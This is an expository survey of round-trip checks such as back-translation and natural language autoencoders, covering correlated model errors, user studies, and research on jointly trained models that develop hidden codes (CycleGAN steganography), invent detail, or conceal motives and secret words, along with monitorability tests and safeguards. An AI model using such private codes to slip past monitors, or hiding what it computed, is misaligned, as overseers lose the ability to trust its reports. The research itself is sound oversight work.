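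Something similar happens with code. In *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), a language model translated faulty programs from one programming language to another. Of 4,318 programs that gave wrong answers, 3,881 (90%) still did after translation. Some of the rest passed their tests because the translation had repaired the fault, so a round trip through such a model would hide those faults.

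None of these experiments tests today's strongest models on text they know well. These models have probably seen many standard contracts, safety warnings and medical leaflets, so they could have learned their conventions without fine-tuning by the user. Planting errors in such documents would show whether the models repair those errors.

### Independent work with the same mistakes

Using a different model as the reconstructor helps only if that model doesn't hide the same errors. Software engineers faced a similar problem with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter accepts the answer that most of the programs give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

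*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

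Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by calculating an angle between the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these angles. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times because of this fault and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students had independently overlooked the same difficult part of the task.

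Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent faults that cause programs to fail together.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson used essentially the same specification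 but did not blame it. Either way, the task itself can lead different programmers or models to the same mistake.

### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

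On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised two models' rate of agreement on their joint errors by only about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. A typical pair with neither in common still agreed on about 40% of their joint errors. Models of similar size also agreed more often. On the second leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5 more points of agreement, and the effect was larger when both models were accurate.

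These comparisons with random guessing probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers on a test are more tempting than others, so even two people with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. But the cause of the agreement hardly matters for a round trip, because two reconstructors can hide the same error even if they learned the habit from different texts.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations for forecasting errors. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But the correlation reflects the unpredictability of events as well as the models' shared habits, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

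All these experiments measure mistakes in answers, programs or forecasts, not how often two reconstructors repair the same planted error. They give good reason to doubt that reconstructors are independent, but they don't show how many hidden errors a second reconstructor would reveal.

### Changing or adding reconstructors

In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing a model from another family, the simplest remedy, barely reduced shared errors on average. Individual pairs of models differed much more. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the set of questions. A user would therefore learn more by testing a few candidate models on planted errors than by checking who developed them.

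Adding several models has diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the estimate is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges and the measured correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

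A smaller benefit can still be useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, individual programs failed an average of 387 times per million tests, while groups of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written them all. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

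If a reviewer examines every output that any reconstructor flags, one model that keeps "should" is enough to expose the error, though this raises more false alarms than requiring a majority vote would.

Oksanen's results support a more specific remedy, using a reconstructor that hasn't trained on the documents it checks. The original EuroLLM exposed far more errors than the fine-tuned version. It also produced more alerts on unaltered translations, though some may have pointed to real differences. Users should therefore choose a reconstructor by how many planted errors it exposes rather than by how well it translates.

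However, an untuned model may still know the source from its original training. Oksanen suggests instead including translations with errors in the training data and teaching the back-translator to keep the errors. Nobody has tested whether this would work.

### Adding a different kind of check

Before fine-tuning, EuroLLM did no better than chance as a direct checker, flagging 19% of all planted errors and 19% of the unaltered translations. With three examples in the prompt, it flagged almost everything. Back-translation was by far the better method with this model when there was no suitable training data. Ki and colleagues also found that, in all five languages, answering questions from a back-translation separated serious errors from minor ones better than answering them directly from the translation.

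The original back-translator was best at detecting errors in numbers and units, while the fine-tuned checker was best at opposite words, obligations and negations. Following up every flag from either method would catch at least 96% of errors over the five types, but it would also mean examining at least 24% of the unaltered translations.

A simple program that compares the numbers and units in the two versions, without using a language model, did the back-translator's part of this work with far fewer alerts. It caught every planted number and unit error and flagged 0.8% of the unaltered translations. Together with the fine-tuned checker, it detected 97% of the errors and flagged 4% of the unaltered text. The main drawback was that the pair also flagged 39% of the harmless edits, because the program flagged changes such as a different thousands separator or "N·m" in place of "Nm".

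Checks that work differently can still find mostly the same errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compares back-translation with another score for finding bad English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. The other score depends mainly on how unusual the Pali passage is, and very little on the translation. Each method selected 600 of 3,000 translations for review. Back-translation found 139 of about 207 major errors and the other score found 147, but both found 128 of the same errors.

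Reviewing everything that either method selected would therefore find 158 of the errors, or 76%. If the methods had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 187, or 90%. The sample included many risky passages by design, so the percentages don't apply to the whole collection. The methods probably overlap because difficult passages tend to have both unusual source text and obvious damage in the back-translation, so both methods miss errors in ordinary-looking passages.

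## Training on the round-trip score: hidden codes and invented detail

A round-trip score used only to grade finished outputs doesn't affect how the generator produces them. Training on the score favors anything in the output that helps the reconstructor recover the source, even if a reader can't see it or would call it false. The problem is worse when both models train together, because the reconstructor can then learn to use any regularity in the generator's outputs. Moriakov and colleagues proved that the score can't rule out a private code between the two models, and experiments show that ordinary training can produce one.

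### Roof details in a plain gray patch

In an early case, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, using about 1,000 of each. The generated maps had to look real and let the reconstructor recover the photographs. These goals conflict because a map doesn't show the color of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs fit the same map.

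The researchers then tried a photograph from outside the training set. The reconstruction was almost identical to it, including a pattern of black dots on a white roof, but the intermediate map showed the roof as plain gray. When the researchers increased the local contrast of the generated maps, areas that had looked empty contained a faint, fine-grained pattern that a real map lacked.

To find out whether the reconstructor was using this pattern, they added random noise n to each map y and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

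V = mean of ‖R(y + n) − R(y)‖

Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, changed the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels had little effect. So the reconstructor got most of the photograph's detail from the fine pattern rather than from the roads and buildings visible on the map.

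The pattern worked like a code whose parts could be added together. The researchers edited a tree into a grass field in a photograph and recorded how the generated map changed, then did the same with a tree in another place. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees.

They could also make the reconstructor produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map. The reconstructor became sensitive to weaker patterns as training went on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, describes the case as collusion between the networks. The penalty on round-trip differences is enough to explain the behavior without the plan that the word "collusion" may suggest.

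A near-perfect round trip was therefore weak evidence that the visible map was accurate. A map with a road in the wrong place could probably have scored just as well if it contained the right faint pattern.

### Putting a model's activations into words

A generator that writes text can also pass information through word order, odd phrasing or false statements that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. The main current case is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced in May 2026. It is meant to show what a language model represents internally but doesn't write.

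As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. People can't read activations directly. In a natural language autoencoder, the source is one activation from the model under study, the target model. The generator describes it in a few short paragraphs of English, called an explanation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the numbers from the explanation alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the method needs a round trip because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can write the correct explanation to train on.

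Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two models to minimize the average squared error:

L = mean of ‖h − R(G(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

In this formula, h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the round trip gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

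Both models start as copies of the target model. The generator receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Without further training, the generator responds with nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token.

The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage of text and describes what a language model might be "thinking" where the passage stops. The generator learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the descriptions. This gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. The researchers then train the two models together on the round-trip error, which raises the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

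The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true. In early runs without the warm start, some generators eventually wrote garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The final method keeps the text readable with the warm start and a penalty for drifting away from normal language. Explanations are also limited to about 500 tokens, which is shorter than the passages, so the generator can't copy the target model's entire input, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

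The generator and reconstructor are copies of the same model, learn from the same descriptions by Claude, and then adapt to each other. If shared bias can hide errors in any setup, it should be able to do so in this one.

### False details on the right theme

Many explanations include claims about the text the target model was reading, which a reader can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each with the text. Haiku made some mistakes, but the differences between types of claim are large.

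| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage didn't mention. Others are harder to account for. The explanation of a couplet about a hungry rabbit quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

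The round-trip score (FVE) rose during joint training, but the rate of false claims among those that could be checked stayed roughly flat.

The researchers also tested whether the reconstructor could identify the false claims. They deleted one claim c at a time from an explanation z and measured how much the error grew:

Δ(c) = ‖h − R(z without c)‖² − ‖h − R(z)‖²

On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. But among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. This suggests how training can reward invented details. If an explanation names a king who isn't in the passage, the reconstructor can still infer from the name which dynasty the passage is about.

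Both differences were noisy for individual texts. A large Δ may mean that a claim is true or that it is false but useful, and a small Δ may mean that a true claim repeats another part of the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on single claims.

Repetition was a more practical sign that a claim was true. When explanations were generated for the last ten tokens of each text, claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier ones. This may be partly because themes recur more often than details and are also more often true. Repetition can also mislead when a model makes the same mistake every time, as happened with SelfCheckGPT.

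All these tests check claims about the text. The main reason to use the method is to learn about the target model's reasoning, and claims about that reasoning can't be checked against a text. Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming any finding by another method.

### Evidence that the explanations carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such confirmation in several investigations. In one, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a software tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer before using the tool. Using a separate method that traces how internal features affect an answer, the researchers also found that the model had computed a number ending in 91 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's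 result.

In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The explanations had pointed to a real cause, which a person could confirm from the training data alone.

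The researchers also edited explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes to the target model's activations. In one test, they told the model in its instructions that it would be rewarded for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change had less effect.

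This is good evidence that the reconstructor interprets "reward" and "penalty" in roughly their ordinary sense. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was true, because such a reconstructor might produce a useful change even from an inaccurate explanation. A similar edit that replaced a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" worked only about half the time.

In an auditing exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Agents that could read explanations, but had no access to the training data that created the motive, found it in only 12% to 15% of attempts. But agents without the explanations found it less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for studying activations.

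*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, guessed a blogger's age, the period in which a piece of prose was written, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This partly answers the objection that the generator only guesses the text around an activation and then comments on it, as any language model could.

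The explanations had therefore brought out something that the model couldn't report from the text. Mossing is also an author of the original Anthropic paper, so this isn't fully independent support. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so explanations had less to add.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each altered model and had the generator describe the difference. For most of the altered models, the description revealed the word.

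### Identifying an activation without describing it

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, and *Cycle consistent activation oracles* gives his early results with Qwen3-8B. For the warm start, he trains the generator to answer questions about activations and predict nearby tokens, instead of training it on Claude's summaries. He then trains it on the round trip, with descriptions of at most 128 tokens.

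Chalnev reconstructed 1,000 activations from their descriptions and looked for the closest match to each reconstruction among the originals. This match was correct 95.7% of the time. But for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the description said that Sarah was giving away marbles. A description can evidently distinguish one activation from 999 others while getting the person and the object wrong.

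The descriptions also left out information that the activations contained. For multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a *linear probe* (a simple classifier applied directly to the activation) identified the first digit every time. The descriptions included that digit only 52% of the time and never gave the full answer. In classifying texts as positive or negative, the probe was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the descriptions.

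Chalnev raises another difficulty, which also applies to the results on age and native language. A generator that can infer the text's topic from an activation can draw its own conclusions and report them as if they had been in the activation. For example, if it infers that a problem is 4 × 7, it could write "28" whether or not the target model had reached that answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that identifying an activation is different from describing it correctly.

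*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures how much the two can differ. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote short, true accounts, such as what the user had asked for. It then changed one or two claims in each account to produce as many as eight false versions. Another model, the judge, read either the explanation or the conversation itself and had to pick the true account. In an easier test, the false choices were accounts of other conversations.

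Each score is the share of false accounts that the judge ranked below the true one. The wording of the choices can reveal the answer, so Denamganaï also gave the judge evidence from the wrong conversation.

| What the judge read | Accounts of other conversations | Altered accounts | Altered accounts, wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |
| Conversation | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |

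With altered accounts, the right explanation raised the score from a baseline of 0.563 to 0.615, closing 12% of the gap to a perfect score. Reading the conversation itself closed 99.7% of the gap. On another model, Gemma-3-12B, explanations closed 26%. A reader can usually tell from an explanation which conversation it belongs to, but gets little help in deciding which of two similar statements about that conversation is true.

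These accounts concern the text, which a reader could check. Denamganaï therefore added a test of something a reader can't determine from the text, namely whether a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A separate run without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and a judge could infer little about its effect from them.

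Bazzani and Mossing also found that explanations stopped improving on a similar task early in training. They suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without a hint. Denamganaï's probe results suggest instead that this information is lost between the activation and the explanation, at least for the two models and the text position he tested.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests whether the score depends on specific claims. Dingeto took explanations from a publicly released pair for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% affected the reconstruction by more than a small threshold when replaced. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject rather than the details.

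The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a control test, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the details may never have been in the activation, in which case the generator had to leave them out or invent them.

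The warm start seems to strongly affect how plausible the invented details are. Denamganaï cites an experiment that warm-started a pair of models on deliberately implausible descriptions. After joint training, that pair reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an ordinary pair. But only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary pair.

### Safeguards for models that train together

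Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to stop a pair of models from developing a hidden code. Most of the evidence comes from tests on pairs that have already been trained, which can reveal a code but don't show how to prevent one.

| Safeguard | Tested on finished pairs | Tested in training |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reconstructor | not applicable | used for captions, but not compared with joint training |
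| Use a reconstructor from outside the pair | yes, reveals codes | proposed for activations |
| Paraphrase the output before reconstruction | yes, small loss of score | not in these experiments |
| Penalize drift from normal language | not applicable | standard, but its effect is not measured separately |

A frozen reconstructor can't learn a code that the generator happens to start using. CycleCap froze its reconstructor and trained only the captioning model. But the generator can still learn to exploit weaknesses that the reconstructor already has. Chu and colleagues held their map-to-photograph network fixed when they found faint patterns that made it produce any photograph they wanted. Joint training had already made that network sensitive to such patterns, so freezing a reconstructor after joint training would be too late. A reconstructor that had never trained with the generator should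 be harder to exploit, though none of the experiments with activations compares the two kinds of reconstructor.

Dingeto trained a generator and reconstructor together on the activations of small target models as they read stories and marketplace scenes. He made these texts by filling the blanks in a template, so he knew exactly what was true in each one. In all five standard runs, the pair developed a code in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. In one case, the code used a detail that the target model had not yet read, so the generator couldn't have known the right value.

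The codes mostly stopped working when Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

The results for released pairs are mixed. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of the Gemma and Qwen pairs and used each to pick out the true accounts. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own. But with Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor gained about 12 percentage points more than Qwen's, which suggests some private conventions. The advantage reversed when he reworded the true accounts, and he has no explanation for this. Both pairs were poor at separating true accounts from altered ones, so codes can't be the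 main reason they failed.

Chalnev proposes using a different kind of model as the reconstructor during training, because a copy of the target model makes it especially easy to score well by guessing the original text. He hasn't tested the idea and isn't sure it would help.

**Paraphrasing.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded finished explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. These results are good evidence against a code based on word order or unusual phrasing, but they don't rule out one based on false content, because a faithful French translation of "Sarah gives away marbles" still has the wrong person and the wrong objects.

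Two other changes lowered the FVE substantially. One rewrote the explanation to make it coherent, which included removing contradictory claims, and the other shortened it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information. They are probably right, but this also means part of the score came from material a careful editor would have removed.

A stricter safeguard would paraphrase every explanation during training, so that the reconstructor never received the generator's exact words. The noise and JPEG tests on CycleGAN suggest that adding slight noise throughout training would be an equivalent for images, since a code that disappears under the noise could not improve the score. Chu and colleagues instead suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, so that the network no longer had to hide it in the visible part, but they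 left this for later work.

**A penalty for drift.** In simplified form, the generator's reward for an explanation z is:

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β log(p(z) / p₀(z))

Here p(z) is the probability that the generator gives to the explanation, and p₀(z) is its probability under a reference model, such as the generator after its warm start. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and Bazzani and Mossing used 0.01. Garbled text gets a large penalty because it is very unlikely under the reference model. But an invented king in a fluent sentence gets almost no penalty, because the reference model also writes such sentences. Even with the penalty, the writing got steadily worse during training in the Anthropic experiments.

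Bazzani and Mossing addressed invented detail more directly. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared the explanations with the text and likely continuations of it, and rewarded accurate claims. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

Using the same truth reward throughout training made the explanations vague instead. For a notice about a Korean-language event at a university, the ordinary generator named the wrong universities, while the one trained with the truth reward wrote of an "academic event or presentation" and a "likely university setting". A vague claim is rarely false, so it avoids the penalty without telling the reader much. The judge also can't check claims about the target model's reasoning, so the reward doesn't cover them.

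Training longer on the round trip doesn't solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. The round-trip score kept improving after that, but the explanations later got worse at identifying a text's historical period and at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that useful information drops out of the explanations when it doesn't help the reconstructor enough.

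They also found that the generator could pass information by copying the text instead of explaining it. One version of their generator received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its longest exact quotation from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full method reached about 0.8. Copying could therefore account for much of the score, although the explanations did no worse on most of the other tests.

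Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the target model further so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial stories and scenes, new generators then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small language model, new generators stated the facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, though still far more often than without RECAP. The method changes the model under study and covers only facts chosen in advance.

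The main advantage of RECAP training is that a probe can then check an explanation against the activation without a reconstruction. Dingeto edited explanations to include lies while keeping the round-trip score as high as possible, which removed about 87% of the score's penalty for lying. A probe on the RECAP-trained model could still tell the lies from true claims, with an AUC of 0.95. On a model without that training, the AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

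## What people do with a back-translation

In most of the experiments so far, a program, a formula or a model compared the reconstruction with the source. When a person does this, an error has to be visible in the back-translation, and the person then has to notice it and act on it:

share of errors caught = share visible × share of visible errors acted on

If 90% of errors are visible in the back-translation and the reader acts on 70% of those, the check catches 63% of the errors. Experiments with planted errors mainly measure how many stay visible, while user studies measure what people decide to do with a translation they can't read.

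### Filling in a form in Czech

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers use machine translation (MT) to write messages for web forms in Czech or Estonian. Each screen showed a form with a message to convey, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants put the message into their own English words, watched the translation appear, and could reword the English until they were satisfied. They then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5.

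Depending on the screen, participants saw a back-translation, red highlights on words that a program flagged as risky, suggested paraphrases, or a combination. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations from all 2,486 completed screens.

Back-translation raised users' confidence by 0.6 points but did not significantly change the quality of the translations. With back-translation as the only aid, confidence averaged 4.15 and quality 4.24. With only the highlights, confidence averaged 2.84 and quality 4.13, so users were much less confident in translations that were almost as good. Across all screens, the correlation between confidence and quality was 0.14.

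On about 31% of the screens, users wrote one complete version and then changed it. When back-translation was the only aid, these changes brought the translation 0.33 points closer to what the user had typed, but they also moved the typed text 0.24 points further from the original message, which cancelled most of the benefit.

One user typed "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation described the son as an Englishman. Adding the word "language" solved the problem. Another user changed "has expired" to "is out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech got worse.

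The extra confidence may have been justified, since translations averaged 4.19 out of 5 and users were often right to trust them. That high average also left little room for improvement. The study didn't have users accept or reject finished translations, so it can't show whether back-translation helps them reject bad ones.

### Medical instructions in Chinese

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese on sentences that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. The 28 sentences came from real emergency-department discharge instructions. For each one, the physicians decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence.

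All the physicians first went through the sentences without help. Then 35 of them saw Google's back-translations, while the other 30 saw a quality label based on COMET-QE, a direct check. The label stated that the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. Three bilingual physicians had already judged how accurate each translation was and how much harm it could do. The table shows the percentage of physicians who made the right decision on seven of the sentences.

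| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Back-translation | Quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure drugs | life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 94 | 53 |
| Draining fluid from a knee | high | 91 | 37 |
| Drinking enough fluids | moderate | 89 | 40 |
| Cause of a fainting spell | moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Drinking and driving while on a painkiller | moderate | 71 | 43 |
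| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | mild | 31 | 23 |

The physicians noticed many of the dangerous errors and acted on them. The gap is partly because the label is weak. COMET-QE gave its lowest rating to only two of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, and gave its highest to another two.

Over all 28 sentences, however, the label helped physicians more than back-translation did. Mehandru and colleagues scored physicians by adding their confidence for each right decision and subtracting it for each wrong one. The label raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation changed it only from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians with back-translations scored higher than those with labels on the bad translations but lower on the good ones.

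A physician who rejected every translation would catch every dangerous error, so some of the advantage in the table may reflect greater caution rather than better judgment. Such caution would lead physicians to reject more safe translations in ordinary use, where fewer translations are dangerous. The researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences, and about a third of the translations carried at least a moderate risk. In an earlier study they cite, Google's translations of discharge instructions risked significant harm in 8% of Chinese sentences and 2% of Spanish ones.

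Back-translation didn't reassure these physicians as it had the people filling in web forms. Afterward, they rated their confidence in using the system at work at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the group with labels. The physicians had probably seen many more errors.

### Sharing a translation with a neighbor

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other aids. They asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish to decide whether each of 20 translated sentences about COVID-19 was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor or needed a bilingual's review. The researchers had used five bilinguals' judgments to choose ten good translations and ten bad ones.

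Participants decided first without help and then again with one of four aids, with 18 people in each group:

- a back-translation by Google Translate
- a table of questions about the sentence, with answers drawn from the original and from the back-translation, as in AskQE
- a short assessment of the translation written by Llama 3 70B
- highlights on the Spanish words that xCOMET, a direct checker, had marked as errors

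The table gives percentages. The last two columns show decisions made with the aid.

| Aid | Right decisions, before → after | Good translations shared | Bad translations held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 60.3 → 71.6 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| Question table | 65.9 → 76.5 | 84.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama's explanation | 63.4 → 69.3 | 70.9 | 68.1 |
| Highlights | 59.3 → 64.7 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

Back-translation improved decisions the most, by 11.3 percentage points, which the paper reports as an 18.7% increase relative to the starting level. The question table, which also relies on back-translation, gained 10.6 points and finished highest because its group had started higher. Highlights helped least, probably because participants couldn't read the highlighted words.

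Ki and colleagues also measured *over-reliance*, which they define as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. This happened in 7.2% of decisions with back-translation and 13.3% with Llama's explanations. Almost all of the difference came from participants changing their minds and deciding not to share a good translation, which happened 31 times with explanations and 10 times with back-translations. They switched to sharing a bad translation, the error that the term "over-reliance" suggests, about equally often (17 times with explanations and 16 times with back-translations).

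Back-translation therefore had the advantage of causing fewer false alarms than explanations. People with explanations held back slightly more of the bad translations, though with groups this small the difference could be chance. Llama 3 is an old model, and a current one would probably write more accurate explanations.

Half of these translations were bad, far more than most users would see. If only 10% were bad and people behaved the same way, 6.9% of the translations they shared without help would be bad, compared with 5.0% with back-translation and 3.9% with the question table.

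Participants probably overlooked or excused many visible errors. Nine of the ten bad translations contained planted errors of the kinds used in the AskQE experiment. If about 88% stayed visible after back-translation, as GPT-4's judgments in that experiment suggest, participants acted on only about 70% of the visible ones. They would then have failed to act on more visible errors than the back-translation hid. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten sentences and GPT-4 had an easier task.

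Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which aid worked, because they rated back-translation, the question table and the explanations equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

None of these three studies separates errors that readers overlooked from errors that the back-translator had repaired. Training readers or improving the display could help with overlooked errors but not with repaired ones. All three studies used general translation systems. As Oksanen points out, none tested a back-translator fine-tuned on the documents it checks, which would probably hide more errors.

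### Telling spreadsheet users what the code does

People who use a model to write code often can't read the code, much as the physicians couldn't read Chinese. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built a spreadsheet tool for them. The user types a request in English, and Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, writes a Python program and runs it. The user sees the result but not the program. One version of the tool also restates the program as a list of steps in plain English.

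The tool derives this restatement from the code with fixed rules instead of a second language model, so it can't silently correct the program's mistakes.

One task was to count the Super Bowls New Orleans had won. Codex sometimes counted the games played in New Orleans instead. The number alone could have looked plausible, but the restatement contained the step "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans". One participant saw at once that the tool had picked the wrong column and told it to use the winners column.

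Users could also edit the steps and submit them as a new request, which works only if the restatement leads back to the same program. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving Codex the restatement and comparing the new program's results with the original's. They compared results rather than code because Codex often added harmless lines. The results matched about 85% of the time, both for 126 test requests and for 191 requests from participants.

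As with any round trip, this 85% only approximates the share of faithful restatements, because Codex may have misinterpreted a good one or filled in what a bad one left out.

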